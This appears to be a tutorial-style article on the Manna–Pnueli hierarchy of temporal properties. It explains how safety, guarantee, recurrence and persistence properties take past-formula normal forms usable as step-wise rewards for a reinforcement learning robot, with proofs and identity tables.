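# Past-time normal forms of temporal properties and their use as rewards on monitor states

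## Traces, formulas about the past, and rewards

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on how a system behaves over time, such as "the robot never enters the stairwell" or "every request eventually gets an answer". Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in 1977, and engineers have since used it to check hardware, protocols and programs against their specifications. Reinforcement learning methods train an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) at each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Training an agent to meet a temporal requirement therefore means turning the requirement into rewards. This is difficult because an LTL requirement is true or false of an entire infinite run, while a reward must be given at each step, when only the beginning of the run exists.

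*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) sorts temporal requirements into classes. In the four basic classes, every requirement that LTL can express can be written as a statement about the past, preceded by "always", "eventually", "infinitely often" or "from some step on, always". A statement about the past is either true or false at every step, so a designer can use its truth value as a reward of 0 or 1. The example throughout is a robot that delivers parcels and recharges its battery.

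### Traces and operators

A *label* is the set of atomic facts that are true at one step. If d stands for "the robot makes a delivery at this step" and c for "the robot recharges at this step", the possible labels are {d}, {c}, {c, d} and the empty set ∅. A *trace* is an infinite sequence of labels, with the steps numbered from 0, and a *prefix* is a non-empty finite initial part of a trace. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same conventions to extend logics for finite traces to infinite ones. Programs that stop can also be described by infinite traces, because Manna and Pnueli pad a finite run with endless copies of a state or with dummy events.

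An LTL formula is either true or false at each step of a trace. The formula d is true at step i when label i contains d. The connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) have their usual meanings at a single step. The truth of a formula with temporal operators can also depend on other steps. In the table, a and b are any formulas.

| Operator | Name | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
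| X a | next | a is true at step i + 1 |
| F a | eventually | a is true at some step j ≥ i |
| G a | always | a is true at every step j ≥ i |
| a U b | until | b is true at some step j ≥ i, and a at every step from i to j − 1 |
| a W b | weak until | a U b is true, or G a is true |
| Y a | yesterday | i > 0 and a is true at step i − 1 |
| Z a | weak yesterday | i = 0 or a is true at step i − 1 |
| O a | once | a is true at some step j ≤ i |
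| H a | historically | a is true at every step j ≤ i |
| a S b | since | b is true at some step j ≤ i, and a at every step from j + 1 to i |
| a B b | weak since | a S b is true, or H a is true |

The letters for the past operators mostly follow *Bounded Model Checking for Past LTL* (Benedetti and Cimatti, 2003). Weak since has no settled letter, but *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) defines it as "since, or historically", as Manna and Pnueli did in 1990.

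Y and Z agree at every step except step 0. Step 0 has no previous step, so Y a is false there and Z a is true, whatever a is. It follows that ¬Y a is equivalent to Z ¬a, not to Y ¬a. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) has a formula for the first occurrence of an event. For deliveries it is d ∧ ¬Y O d, which means that there is a delivery now and there was none at any earlier step. An equivalent form is d ∧ Z H ¬d. If a designer writes Y H ¬d instead of Z H ¬d, the formula is still correct on most traces, but on a trace with a delivery at step 0, no step counts as the first delivery, so a reward for the first delivery is never given.

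The running example is the formula

p = (¬c) S d,

which is true when a delivery has happened and there has been no recharge since. It becomes true at the step of the delivery itself and false at the step of the recharge. (If both fell on one step, p would be true there, since the table only rules out recharges *after* the delivery. Let the charging dock and the customer be in different places, so that this never happens.) On a trace that begins ∅, ∅, {d}, ∅, {c}, ∅, {d}, the values of p are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The weak version, (¬c) B d, has the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The two differ only at the start, before anything has happened: S needs a delivery somewhere in the past, while for B it is enough that no recharge has occurred so far.

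### What a prefix can settle

A *past formula* contains no future operators. Each past operator refers only to the current step and the finitely many steps before it, so the formula's truth at step i depends only on labels 0 to i. Someone who has watched the robot up to step i can therefore tell whether the formula holds at that step, and later steps won't change the answer.

When F b, "b eventually happens", is judged at step 0, a prefix without b cannot settle it, however long it is, because b may occur at the next step or never. Once b occurs, F b is true for good, but no prefix can ever show that it is false. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a learning method built around requirements that no finite prefix can violate, of which F b is a simple example. No prefix can show that GF b, "b happens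 infinitely often", is true or that it is false, since any prefix can be followed by infinitely many occurrences of b or by none.

Manna and Pnueli say that a prefix of length n *end-satisfies* a past formula if the formula is true at step n − 1, the prefix's last step, in some infinite trace that extends the prefix. This is equivalent to the formula being true at that step in every such trace, because labels after step n − 1 don't affect it. For example, {d}, ∅ end-satisfies p, but {d}, ∅, {c} does not.

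### Equivalence at step 0

A trace *satisfies* a formula when the formula is true at step 0 of that trace, and two formulas are equivalent when the same traces satisfy them. *A hierarchy of temporal logics with past* (Laroussinie and Schnoebelen, 1995) calls this initial equivalence. It is weaker than global equivalence, which requires the formulas to agree at every step of every trace. The paper's smallest example of the difference is Y true, which is initially equivalent to "false" because nothing comes before step 0, but is true at every later step.

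The robot's requirement "no delivery before the first recharge" can be written with future operators, as (¬d) W c, or with a past formula inside, as G(d → O c). The two formulas agree at step 0 of every trace, but they can differ at later steps. At step 1 of the trace {c}, {d}, ∅, ∅, …, G(d → O c) is true because the recharge has already happened. (¬d) W c is false there because a delivery happens at step 1 and the recharge at step 0 no longer counts.

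Initial equivalence, the weaker notion, is the right one for specifications, because a specification concerns runs from their beginning. However, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen point out that initially equivalent formulas can replace each other inside "and", "or" and "not", but not inside future operators. For example, if we put a G in front of both formulas, then on the trace above G((¬d) W c) is false, while G G(d → O c) remains true. Ulus makes the related point that the well-known result that past operators add no expressive power to LTL holds for formulas judged at step 0. A monitor that evaluates its formula anew at each step needs both past and future operators.

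Such translations are also easy to get slightly wrong. Laroussinie and Schnoebelen first translate "no problem without a cause at or before it" into future operators as ¬((¬cause) U problem). They correct this in a footnote, because the formula rejects a trace on which cause and problem first appear at the same step. Benedetti and Cimatti print the same formula without the correction, with "failure" in place of "cause".

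### Decision processes and Markov rewards

The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and for each state and action a probability distribution over the next state. That distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A *labelled* Markov decision process adds a function that assigns a label to each state, so every run produces a trace.

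The robot moves in a corridor of three cells, with the dock on the left, the hall in the middle and the customer on the right. The state is the robot's cell, the actions are left, right and wait, and the labels are {c} at the dock, ∅ in the hall and {d} at the customer. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. It may use the whole history of the run, and it is *stationary* if it uses only the current state. A fixed policy gives a probability distribution over traces, and the *satisfaction probability* of a formula is the probability that the trace satisfies it.

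Rewards bring in a different measure of success. Write rₜ for the reward at step t and 𝔼 for the expected value under a policy. The *discounted return*, which Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use to measure a policy's performance, is

𝔼[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. The *average reward* is

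lim inf (1/N) 𝔼[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(N−1)] as N grows,

the long-run reward per step. No finite stretch of the run affects it. The limit inferior, the lowest value that the averages keep coming back to or approaching, is there because under some policies the averages swing for ever without settling. Kazemi and colleagues note that in a finite process with bounded rewards there are always optimal stationary policies for which they do settle.

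Both definitions leave open what a reward may depend on. A *Markov reward* is a function of the current state, the action and the next state. Standard learning algorithms assume rewards of this kind, and many natural instructions break the assumption. Consider "reward a delivery only if the robot has recharged since the last one", with the first delivery free of the condition. As a past formula this is d ∧ ¬Y p: a delivery now, and no outstanding recharge as of yesterday. Compare two histories in the corridor:

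- customer, hall, dock, hall, customer
- customer, hall, customer, hall, customer

Both histories end with the same move, right from the hall to the customer, but the final delivery earns 1 on the route through the dock and 0 on the other. A Markov reward on the robot's position receives the same inputs in both cases (hall, right, customer), so it must return the same number and cannot implement the instruction. The histories differ in the value of p just before the last move, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. A small machine running beside the robot can store this bit, so that the reward becomes a function of position and bit.

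Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a learner without the bit. Their robot earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it, but its state shows only current requests and deliveries. Depending on how common requests are and how large the penalty for making coffee is, the robot may learn to make it always or never, regardless of what the user wants. Adding a variable for "an order is open" fixes this. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give a similar example on a 12-by-9 grid, where the agent earns 1 for reaching the office after visiting the coffee machine, so being at the office does not determine whether it has earned anything.

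Past formulas are a compact way to write such rewards. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* assigns a number to each of several past formulas, and the reward at a step is the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true at that step. Assigning 1 to d gives the robot 1 for every delivery, which is a Markov reward because the label depends on the state. Assigning 1 to O d instead gives the robot 1 at every step from the first delivery onwards, and assigning 1 to d ∧ ¬Y O d rewards only the first delivery.

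### Four objectives from one past formula

A past formula p produces a 0 or a 1 at every step of a run. Manna and Pnueli turn this infinite sequence into an objective for the entire run in four ways. A trace satisfies G p when all its prefixes end-satisfy p, F p when at least one does, GF p when infinitely many do, and FG p when all but finitely many do. These forms define the classes they call safety, guarantee, recurrence and persistence, respectively.

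For the robot the four objectives amount to the following:

- **G p**: there is a delivery at step 0 and never a recharge afterwards. A robot that starts in the hall cannot achieve this, whatever its policy.
- **F p**: there is at least one delivery. Recharging is irrelevant, since p is true at the step of any delivery.
- **GF p**: either the deliveries never stop, with as many recharges in between as the robot likes, or there is a last delivery and no recharge after it.
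- **FG p**: there is some delivery after which the robot never recharges again. It may or may not make further deliveries.

Five runs are enough to tell them apart.

| Run | Values of p | G p | F p | GF p | FG p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, then the hall for ever | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hall, customer, then the hall for ever | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Customer, hall, dock, hall, and round again for ever | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, … | no | yes | yes | no |
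| Customer, hall, dock, then the hall for ever | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, … | no | yes | no | no |
| Hall for ever | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | no | no | no | no |

The run that circles between customer and dock is the only one of the five in which the robot does useful work indefinitely, and it fails FG p because the robot keeps recharging. Its first four steps are identical to those of the run that ends in the hall for good. After those four steps, F p is known to be true and G p is known to be false, but GF p and FG p are undecided and remain so however long the robot runs.

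## The four classes and the normal-form theorem

Manna and Pnueli define four classes of properties without using formulas. They take a set of finite sequences, treat its members as the good prefixes, and build a set of traces from it in four ways, each of which gives one class. The normal-form theorem connects these classes with the forms G p, F p, GF p and FG p, where p is a past formula.

### Four operators on sets of prefixes

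A *property* is a set of traces, for example the set of all traces with at least one delivery. Let Φ be any set of non-empty finite sequences of labels.

| Operator | A trace belongs to the result when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A(Φ) | all its prefixes are in Φ | safety |
| E(Φ) | at least one of its prefixes is in Φ | guarantee |
| R(Φ) | infinitely many of its prefixes are in Φ | recurrence |
| P(Φ) | all but finitely many of its prefixes are in Φ | persistence |

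A property is a safety property if it equals A(Φ) for some Φ, and the other three classes are defined the same way, each with its own operator. The definition does not restrict Φ, which may even be a set that no computer program can recognise.

For example, suppose that each step carries exactly one of the letters a and b, and let Φ contain the sequences made of one or more a's followed by zero or more b's. Then A(Φ) contains the trace a, a, a, … and every trace in which a block of a's is followed by b's forever. The set E(Φ) is much larger. It contains every trace that begins with a, because the single letter a is already a good prefix.

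Now let Φ be the set of finite sequences that end in b. Then R(Φ) is the set of traces with infinitely many b's, and P(Φ) is the set of traces that have only b's from some step on. The trace a, b, a, b, … is in R(Φ) but not in P(Φ).

The operators come in dual pairs. Φᶜ denotes the set of non-empty finite sequences outside Φ. A trace is outside A(Φ) exactly when at least one prefix is in Φᶜ, so the complement of A(Φ) is E(Φᶜ). A trace is outside R(Φ) exactly when only finitely many prefixes are in Φ, so the complement of R(Φ) is P(Φᶜ). The complement of a safety property is therefore a guarantee property and vice versa, and recurrence and persistence are related in the same way. In formulas, ¬G p is equivalent to F ¬p, and ¬GF p to FG ¬p.

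### Why "infinitely many b" is neither safety nor guarantee

We can show that a property is a safety property by finding one suitable Φ, but to show that it isn't, we have to rule out every Φ. Manna and Pnueli reduce this to checking a single candidate, the set Pref(Π) of all prefixes of traces in the property Π. The property is a safety property if and only if Π = A(Pref(Π)).

The "if" part is immediate. For the "only if" part, suppose Π = A(Φ). Every prefix of a trace in Π is in Φ, so Pref(Π) is a subset of Φ, and A(Pref(Π)) is a subset of A(Φ) = Π. Conversely, every trace in Π has all its prefixes in Pref(Π), so Π is a subset of A(Pref(Π)). Since Pref(Π) is a subset of every Φ with A(Φ) = Π, it is the smallest such set.

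Let Π be "infinitely many b". Any finite sequence can continue with infinitely many b's or with none, so it is a prefix of some trace in Π and of some trace in its complement, "only finitely many b's". For both properties the test therefore gives the set of all traces, so neither is a safety property. Since the complement of Π is not a safety property, Π is not a guarantee property, by duality.

"Infinitely many b's" is the conjunction of the guarantee properties "at least one b", "at least two b's", "at least three b's" and so on. Manna and Pnueli show that every recurrence property is a countable intersection of guarantee properties in this way. They express this in topological terms, defining the distance between two traces that first differ at step j as 2 to the power −j. The safety properties are then the closed sets, the guarantee properties are the open sets, the recurrence properties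 are the countable intersections of open sets, and the persistence properties are the countable unions of closed sets.

### The theorem and its history

Let Π be a property that some LTL formula expresses. The theorem has four parts:

- Π is a safety property if and only if G p expresses it for some past formula p.
- Π is a guarantee property if and only if F p expresses it for some past formula p.
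- Π is a recurrence property if and only if GF p expresses it for some past formula p.
- Π is a persistence property if and only if FG p expresses it for some past formula p.

The classes allow arbitrary sets of prefixes, so it is not obvious that a past formula is enough. A recurrence property is R(Φ) for some set Φ, but that Φ may be very irregular even when a short LTL formula expresses the property. The theorem guarantees that the same LTL property can also be written as R(Φ′), where a past formula defines Φ′.

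*Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop et al., 2026) traces the hierarchy to *The Glory of the Past*, a 1985 paper by Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck. Manna and Pnueli described it in detail and named it in 1990, and Chang, Manna and Pnueli (1992) characterised the same classes by formulas that contain only future operators. The 1990 paper states the theorem but leaves the proof to Zuck's 1986 thesis. The 1992 proof also has gaps. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (Cimatti, Geatti et al., 2022) describes the 1992 argument for safety as a sketch that relies on two difficult translations from other works. It also points out that some authors still presented the future-only result for safety as an open problem in 2021. More recent papers fill these gaps.

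One direction of the theorem follows from the definition of end-satisfaction. Let Φ be the set of finite sequences that end-satisfy p. A trace satisfies G p exactly when all its prefixes are in Φ, so G p expresses A(Φ), a safety property. Similarly, F p expresses E(Φ), GF p expresses R(Φ) and FG p expresses P(Φ).

The other direction takes more work. The proof turns an arbitrary LTL formula into conditions on prefixes, turns those conditions into past formulas, and then handles each class separately.

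### From an LTL formula to conditions on prefixes

Weinhuber and colleagues translate every LTL formula into a Boolean combination of conditions of the form "infinitely many prefixes satisfy ψ" or "all but finitely many prefixes satisfy ψ". Each ψ is a formula with future operators, evaluated on the finite prefix from its first label to its last. They start with the rewriting procedure from Esparza, Rubio and Sickert's *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023), which the next section covers. Some of the pieces it produces are formulas GF σ in which a finite stretch of the trace is always enough to confirm σ.

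Turning GF σ into a condition on prefixes is difficult because a single occurrence of σ can be counted in infinitely many prefixes. Let σ be d ∧ F c, "a delivery now and a recharge later". On the trace {d}, {c}, ∅, ∅, …, σ is true only at step 0, so GF σ is false. Yet every prefix with two or more labels contains a delivery followed by a recharge, so infinitely many prefixes satisfy "σ is true somewhere". Counting only the prefixes that end with a recharge gives the right answer on this trace but not on {d}, {c}, {c}, {c}, …, where GF σ is also false but infinitely many prefixes are counted because the single delivery pairs with every recharge.

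Weinhuber and colleagues solve the problem with what they call *tight completion*, which counts a prefix only if its last step is the first to confirm σ for some starting step. Each starting step then has at most one end, and an end never comes before its start, so there are infinitely many ends exactly when infinitely many starting steps have one. In the example, the prefixes that count end with the first recharge after some delivery. With the running formula p = (¬c) S d, the past formula for these prefixes is c ∧ Y p, so GF(d ∧ F c) is equivalent to GF(c ∧ Y p).

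### From conditions on prefixes to past formulas

The formula ψ still contains future operators. Cimatti and colleagues list as a known result that future formulas on finite sequences define the same sets of finite sequences as past formulas. The proofs use automata. A *deterministic finite automaton* has finitely many states and starts in a fixed one. It reads one label at a time and moves to a state determined by the label and the current state. It accepts a finite sequence if it is in a designated final state after reading the last label.

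A *counter* in such an automaton is a list of two or more different states together with a finite sequence u that moves the automaton from each state in the list to the next, and from the last back to the first. An automaton with a counter can count consecutive occurrences of u modulo the length of the list. An automaton without counters is *counter-free*. *Classifying Discrete Temporal Properties* (Wilke, 1999) gives a short proof that if a counter-free automaton accepts a set of finite sequences, then a future formula defines that set. The converse is an older result, which states that if a formula defines a set, the smallest automaton for that set is counter-free.

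The most instructive way to turn a counter-free automaton into a past formula is to break the automaton into simpler machines. The simplest useful one is a *two-state reset*, which has states 0 and 1, and each input sets the state to 1, sets it to 0, or leaves it unchanged. The formula p = (¬c) S d describes such a machine, since a delivery sets the state to 1, a recharge sets it to 0, and nothing else changes it. Krohn and Rhodes proved a general decomposition theorem for automata in the 1960s. Geatti, Montali and Montanari explain that in the counter-free case all the parts are two-state resets. They are arranged in a *cascade*, a sequence in which each machine reads the current label and the states that the machines before it had one step earlier.

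A past formula for each machine follows by working along the line. Let onᵢ and offᵢ be the conditions that switch machine i to 1 and to 0. If the machine starts in state 0, it is in state 1 exactly when

sᵢ = (¬offᵢ) S onᵢ

is true. For the first machine, onᵢ and offᵢ depend only on the current label. For later machines they may also depend on the earlier states of previous machines, which the formulas Y sⱼ describe. If a machine starts in state 1, its formula needs B instead of S, and the machines after it use Z sⱼ instead of Y sⱼ, so that the values at step 0 come out right.

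For example, suppose the machine for p comes first, and a second machine switches to 1 when d ∧ Y p is true and never switches back. Its formula is O(d ∧ Y p), which is true once the robot has made two deliveries without a recharge in between. Each state of the original automaton corresponds to certain combinations of 0s and 1s in the cascade, so it also has a past formula. The disjunction of the formulas for the final states defines the whole set.

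Cohen, Perrin and Pin (1993) base a short proof on a weak version of the decomposition theorem. Wilke uses induction instead, first on the number of states and then on the number of letters. If every letter permutes the states, then no letter changes any state, because the automaton has no counters, and there is little to prove. Otherwise some letter b maps the states onto a smaller set, and Wilke cuts each sequence at every b. The pieces between the b's use fewer letters, and an automaton with fewer states can read each block ending in b as a single letter.

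Wilke's proof produces a future formula. Applying it to the reversed sequences and then replacing "until" with "since" and "next" with "yesterday" gives a past formula. This works because reversal does not introduce counters. If a counter-free automaton has N states, then N repetitions of any word u have the same effect as N + 1 repetitions, whatever comes before and after them. This condition also holds for the reversed set, and the smallest automaton for any set that meets it is counter-free.

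Every LTL formula is equivalent to a Boolean combination of formulas GF p₁, …, GF pₖ, where p₁, …, pₖ are past formulas. This form also covers conditions FG q, which require q to hold on all but finitely many prefixes, because FG q is equivalent to ¬GF ¬q.

### The proof for each class

Let φ be such a Boolean combination, and let Π be the property it expresses. Consider an automaton whose state after each step lists the current truth values of p₁, …, pₖ and all their subformulas. The new values depend only on the new label and the previous values, so the automaton is deterministic. Each state q has a past formula αq, the conjunction of the subformulas true in q and the negations of those false in q. A prefix leads to q exactly when it end-satisfies αq, so the automaton is counter-free.

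**Safety.** If Π is a safety property, then Π = A(Pref(Π)), so we need a past formula that defines Pref(Π). Call a state *live* if some infinite continuation from it gives a trace in Π. A finite sequence is in Pref(Π) exactly when it leads to a live state. Let p be the disjunction of αq over all live states q. Then a finite sequence end-satisfies p exactly when it is in Pref(Π), so G p expresses Π.

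**Guarantee.** If Π is a guarantee property, its complement is a safety property, and ¬φ expresses it. By the previous case, some formula G p also expresses the complement, so F ¬p expresses Π.

**Recurrence.** Suppose that Π is a recurrence property, so Π = R(Φ) for some arbitrary Φ. The *limit set* of a trace is the set of states that the automaton visits infinitely often on that trace. It determines whether the trace satisfies φ, since pᵢ is true infinitely often exactly when pᵢ is true in some state of the limit set. We can therefore call a limit set *accepting* if its traces satisfy φ and *rejecting* if they do not.

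The main step is to show that every limit set K containing an accepting limit set J is also accepting. Choose a state q in J. Let u be a finite sequence of labels that takes the automaton from its start to q. Let v take it from q back to q through exactly the states of J, and let w take it from q back to q through exactly the states of K. We now build a trace from u, w and many copies of v:

u, w, v repeated n₁ times, w, v repeated n₂ times, w, ….

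If the trace repeated v forever after the first w, its limit set would be J, so it would belong to Π and have infinitely many prefixes in Φ. Some of these prefixes end after the first w, and we choose n₁ large enough to include one of them. We choose n₂ in the same way after the next w, and so on. The resulting trace has infinitely many prefixes in Φ, so it belongs to R(Φ) = Π. Its limit set is K, because w occurs infinitely often and v visits no states outside K. Hence K is accepting.

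It follows that a trace satisfies φ exactly when, for some accepting limit set J, the automaton visits every state of J infinitely often. As a formula, this is a disjunction over the accepting sets J of the conjunctions of GF αq for all q in J. Two equivalences turn it into a single GF:

- GF a ∨ GF b is equivalent to GF(a ∨ b).
- GF a ∧ GF b is equivalent to GF(b ∧ Y((¬b) S a)).

The formula inside GF in the second equivalence is true at a step with b if a has occurred earlier and no b has occurred strictly between the two. If a and b both occur infinitely often, there are infinitely many such steps. Conversely, if there are infinitely many such steps, then b occurs infinitely often, and so does a, because the a for each such step occurs at or after the previous such step.

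**Persistence.** The complement of a persistence property is a recurrence property, so some formula GF p expresses the complement. Its negation, FG ¬p, expresses the persistence property. This completes the proof.

The requirement "every delivery is followed by a recharge", G(d → F c), is an example of the recurrence case. A two-state automaton is enough for it. The state is "due" when the last delivery has not yet been followed by a recharge, and "clear" otherwise, so the automaton is in "due" exactly when the running formula p is true. The limit sets {clear} and {clear, due} are accepting, and {due} is rejecting. The construction gives GF ¬p, which means that at infinitely many steps the robot has no outstanding recharge.

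Manna and Pnueli use almost the same repetition argument in their section on automata. Their argument produces several sets of states, each of which the automaton must visit infinitely often, and they only outline how to merge these sets into one. The equivalence for GF a ∧ GF b does this merging in formulas. A *Büchi automaton* accepts when it visits a fixed set of states infinitely often, and a *co-Büchi automaton* accepts when it visits a fixed set only finitely often. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022) matches deterministic Büchi automata with the recurrence properties and deterministic co-Büchi automata with the persistence properties.

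### Different past formulas for the same property

The past formula in a normal form is not unique. The requirement "no delivery before the first recharge" has the normal form G(d → O c), but the construction for safety gives G H(d → O c) because it uses the smallest possible set of prefixes. The past formulas d → O c and H(d → O c) have different values at the last step of the sequence {d}, {c}. There is no delivery at that step, so d → O c is true, but H(d → O c) is false because of the earlier violation. The two formulas are equivalent with G in front, since a single violation makes both false.

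There is even more freedom, since the operator in front can change too:

- G p is equivalent to GF(H p) and to FG(H p).
- F p is equivalent to GF(O p) and to FG(O p).

Once p has failed, H p is false at every later step. So H p is true infinitely often only if p never fails, and in that case H p is true at every step. Similarly, O p stays true once p has been true, so if it is true at one step it is true at all but finitely many. (These are the formulas behind the latched signals that later sections use as rewards.)

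The equivalences show that every safety property and every guarantee property is both a recurrence property and a persistence property. The inclusions also hold for an arbitrary set Φ of prefixes. To prove them, replace Φ with the set of sequences whose prefixes are all in Φ (for safety) or that have at least one prefix in Φ (for guarantee). Both inclusions are strict, because "infinitely many b's" is a recurrence property and its complement, "only finitely many b's", is a persistence property, but neither is a safety or guarantee property.

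Neither recurrence nor persistence contains the other. By duality, persistence properties reverse the condition on limit sets, so every limit set inside an accepting one is also accepting. The property "every delivery is followed by a recharge" fails this condition because {clear, due} is accepting and {due} is not, so no formula of the form FG p can express the property.

### Obligation and reactivity

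Each of the four classes is closed under "and" and "or", but negation leads from a class to its dual. Allowing all Boolean combinations gives two larger classes. An *obligation property* is a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties, and a *reactivity property* is a Boolean combination of recurrence and persistence properties. Their conjunctive forms are

(G p₁ ∨ F q₁) ∧ … ∧ (G pₙ ∨ F qₙ) for obligation, and

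(GF p₁ ∨ FG q₁) ∧ … ∧ (GF pₙ ∨ FG qₙ) for reactivity,

with all pᵢ and qᵢ past formulas. To reach the conjunctive form, we push the negations inward by duality, rearrange the result into a conjunction of disjunctions, and merge formulas of the same kind inside each disjunction. For instance, G p ∨ G q becomes G(H p ∨ H q).

The name "obligation" comes from the case G ¬a ∨ F b, equivalent to F a → F b, which means that if a ever happens, b must happen at some step. The corresponding case for reactivity is GF a → GF b. Manna and Pnueli note that this allows a system to ignore finitely many requests, as long as it answers infinitely many when the requests never stop. They compare several ways a system can respond to an event. The table adapts their list to deliveries and recharges and adds a safety requirement.

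| Class | Requirement | With past formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No delivery before the first recharge | G(d → O c) |
| Guarantee | If there is a delivery at step 0, there is a recharge at some step | F(O(d ∧ ¬Y true) → c) |
| Obligation | If there is ever a delivery, there is a recharge after some delivery | G ¬d ∨ F(c ∧ O d) |
| Recurrence | Every delivery is followed by a recharge | GF ¬p |
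| Persistence | If there is ever a delivery, the robot ends up recharging for ever | FG(O d → c) |
| Reactivity | If there are infinitely many deliveries, there are infinitely many recharges | GF c ∨ FG ¬d |

In the guarantee row, ¬Y true is true only at step 0, so it picks out a delivery at the start.

Every LTL formula expresses a reactivity property, as the translation into a Boolean combination of GF formulas showed. Manna and Pnueli state that for every n there is a reactivity property that needs n + 1 conjuncts, and that the same is true of obligation. So no fixed number of pairs of past formulas p and q is enough for all of LTL.

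Manna and Pnueli also state, without proof, that the obligation properties are exactly those that are both recurrence and persistence properties. It is easy to show that every obligation property belongs to both classes, because safety and guarantee properties do and both classes are closed under "and" and "or".

For properties that LTL can express, the condition on limit sets also gives the converse, that every property that is both a recurrence and a persistence property is an obligation property. Let Π be such a property, and take the automaton from the proof. Divide its states into *components*, where two states are in the same component if the automaton can get from each to the other. If a component contains an accepting limit set, the whole component is accepting, because Π is a recurrence property. If it also contained a rejecting limit set, the whole component would be rejecting,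 because the complement of Π is a recurrence property too. So the limit sets within a component are either all accepting or all rejecting. Every run eventually stays in one component, and it cannot return to a component it has left. A trace is therefore in Π exactly when the automaton enters some accepting component and never leaves it. Entering a given component is a guarantee property and never leaving it after entering is a safety property, and past formulas built from the αq express both. There are finitely many components, so Π is an obligation property.

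The restriction to LTL, or at least to finite automata, is necessary because Manna and Pnueli's statement is false for arbitrary sets of prefixes, which their section allows. A counterexample is the property that a trace begins with some number n of a's and then a b, and that the number of b's after this one is even and at most n. A prefix is good if it has the same form. As a trace goes on, the number of further b's either stops growing or exceeds n, so from some step on its prefixes are either all good or all bad. The property is therefore both a recurrence and a persistence property.

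Suppose it were a Boolean combination of k guarantee properties. Take n larger than k, and start with the trace that has n a's, one b, and then only a's. Add further b's one at a time, each late enough that the prefix before it already ensures every guarantee property the trace had. No guarantee property is then lost, but each added b, up to the n-th, changes whether the trace belongs to the property, so each must add at least one of the k guarantee properties. After k additions the trace has all k, yet the next b still changes membership, which is a contradiction. The property is therefore not an obligation property. No finite automaton can recognise it, because n has no upper limit.

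### Properties that need counting

The theorem applies only to properties that LTL can express, which excludes some very simple ones. The standard example, which Wolper used in 1983 to argue for a richer logic, is "d is true at every even step", with no requirement on the odd steps. It is a safety property because every violation shows up in a finite prefix. If LTL could express it, the proof for safety would give a past formula for its set of prefixes, and the smallest automaton for that set would be counter-free.

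That automaton has three states: "the next step is even", "the next step is odd" and "d was missing at an even step". Reading the label {d} moves it from the first state to the second, and reading {d} again moves it back. This is a counter of length two, so no LTL formula, with or without past operators, expresses the property.

A similar property, "d is true at the even steps and false at the odd steps", does have a normal form, G(d ↔ Z ¬d). At step 0, Z ¬d is true, so d must be true. After that, d must be true exactly when it was false one step earlier. The parity of a step can therefore be determined from the value of d, which is not possible in Wolper's example because d may be true or false at odd steps.

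The *omega-regular* properties are those that finite automata on infinite traces can recognise, and they include "d is true at every even step". Aminof and colleagues explain that the hierarchy extends to all of them if *pure-past linear dynamic logic* replaces past formulas. The operators of this logic contain regular expressions, which describe patterns in the steps leading up to the present. For example, an expression for "any two steps, repeated any number of times" distinguishes even steps from odd ones. According to *The Σ-Chain Product* (2026), cascades of resets recognise exactly the *star-free* sets of finite sequences, which are the sets that past formulas define. The corresponding extension for automata adds parts that can also permute their states, which allows cascades to recognise all regular sets.

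The arguments for the four classes carry over to omega-regular properties with little change. They rely on a deterministic automaton and its limit sets, and use αq only to describe a state by a past formula. The condition "the automaton is in state q" can replace αq, and a deterministic finite-state machine can still output a 0 or a 1 at each step.

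## Finding the past formula, and what the translation costs

The normal-form theorem guarantees that a suitable past formula exists, but its proof goes through automata, a laborious way to find what is often a formula of only a few symbols. A short table of identities covers many common requirements. General procedures handle the rest, but can produce exponentially longer formulas.

### Eight identities

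In the table, a and b are any past formulas, including single facts such as d. The two formulas in each row agree at step 0 of every trace. Most of the identities come from Manna and Pnueli.

| Requirement | Normal form | Class |
|---|---|---|
| a W b | G(a ∨ O b) | safety |
| G(a → X b) | G(Y a → b) | safety |
| G a ∨ G b | G(H a ∨ H b) | safety |
| a U b | F(b ∧ Z H a) | guarantee |
| F a ∧ F b | F(O a ∧ O b) | guarantee |
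| G(a → F b) | GF((¬a) B b) | recurrence |
| GF a ∧ GF b | GF(b ∧ Y((¬b) S a)) | recurrence |
| G(a → FG b) | FG(O a → b) | persistence |

The formula a W b requires a at every step before the first b, and nothing afterwards. O b is false before the first b and true from then on, so a W b can be written as G(a ∨ O b). G(a → X b) requires b at the step after every a, so it can be written as G(Y a → b). Y a is false at step 0, so b may be false there. Replacing Y with Z would wrongly require b at step 0, because Z a is true there.

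G a ∨ G b differs from G(a ∨ b), which also holds when a and b take turns being true. H a ∨ H b is true until a and b have each been false at least once, and it is false from then on.

The formula a U b requires a step where b holds and a has held at every earlier step. At that step, b ∧ Z H a is true. The past formula uses Z instead of Y because b at step 0 is enough to satisfy a U b, and Y H a is false there. F a ∧ F b allows a and b to occur at different steps, and O a ∧ O b is true at the later of the two.

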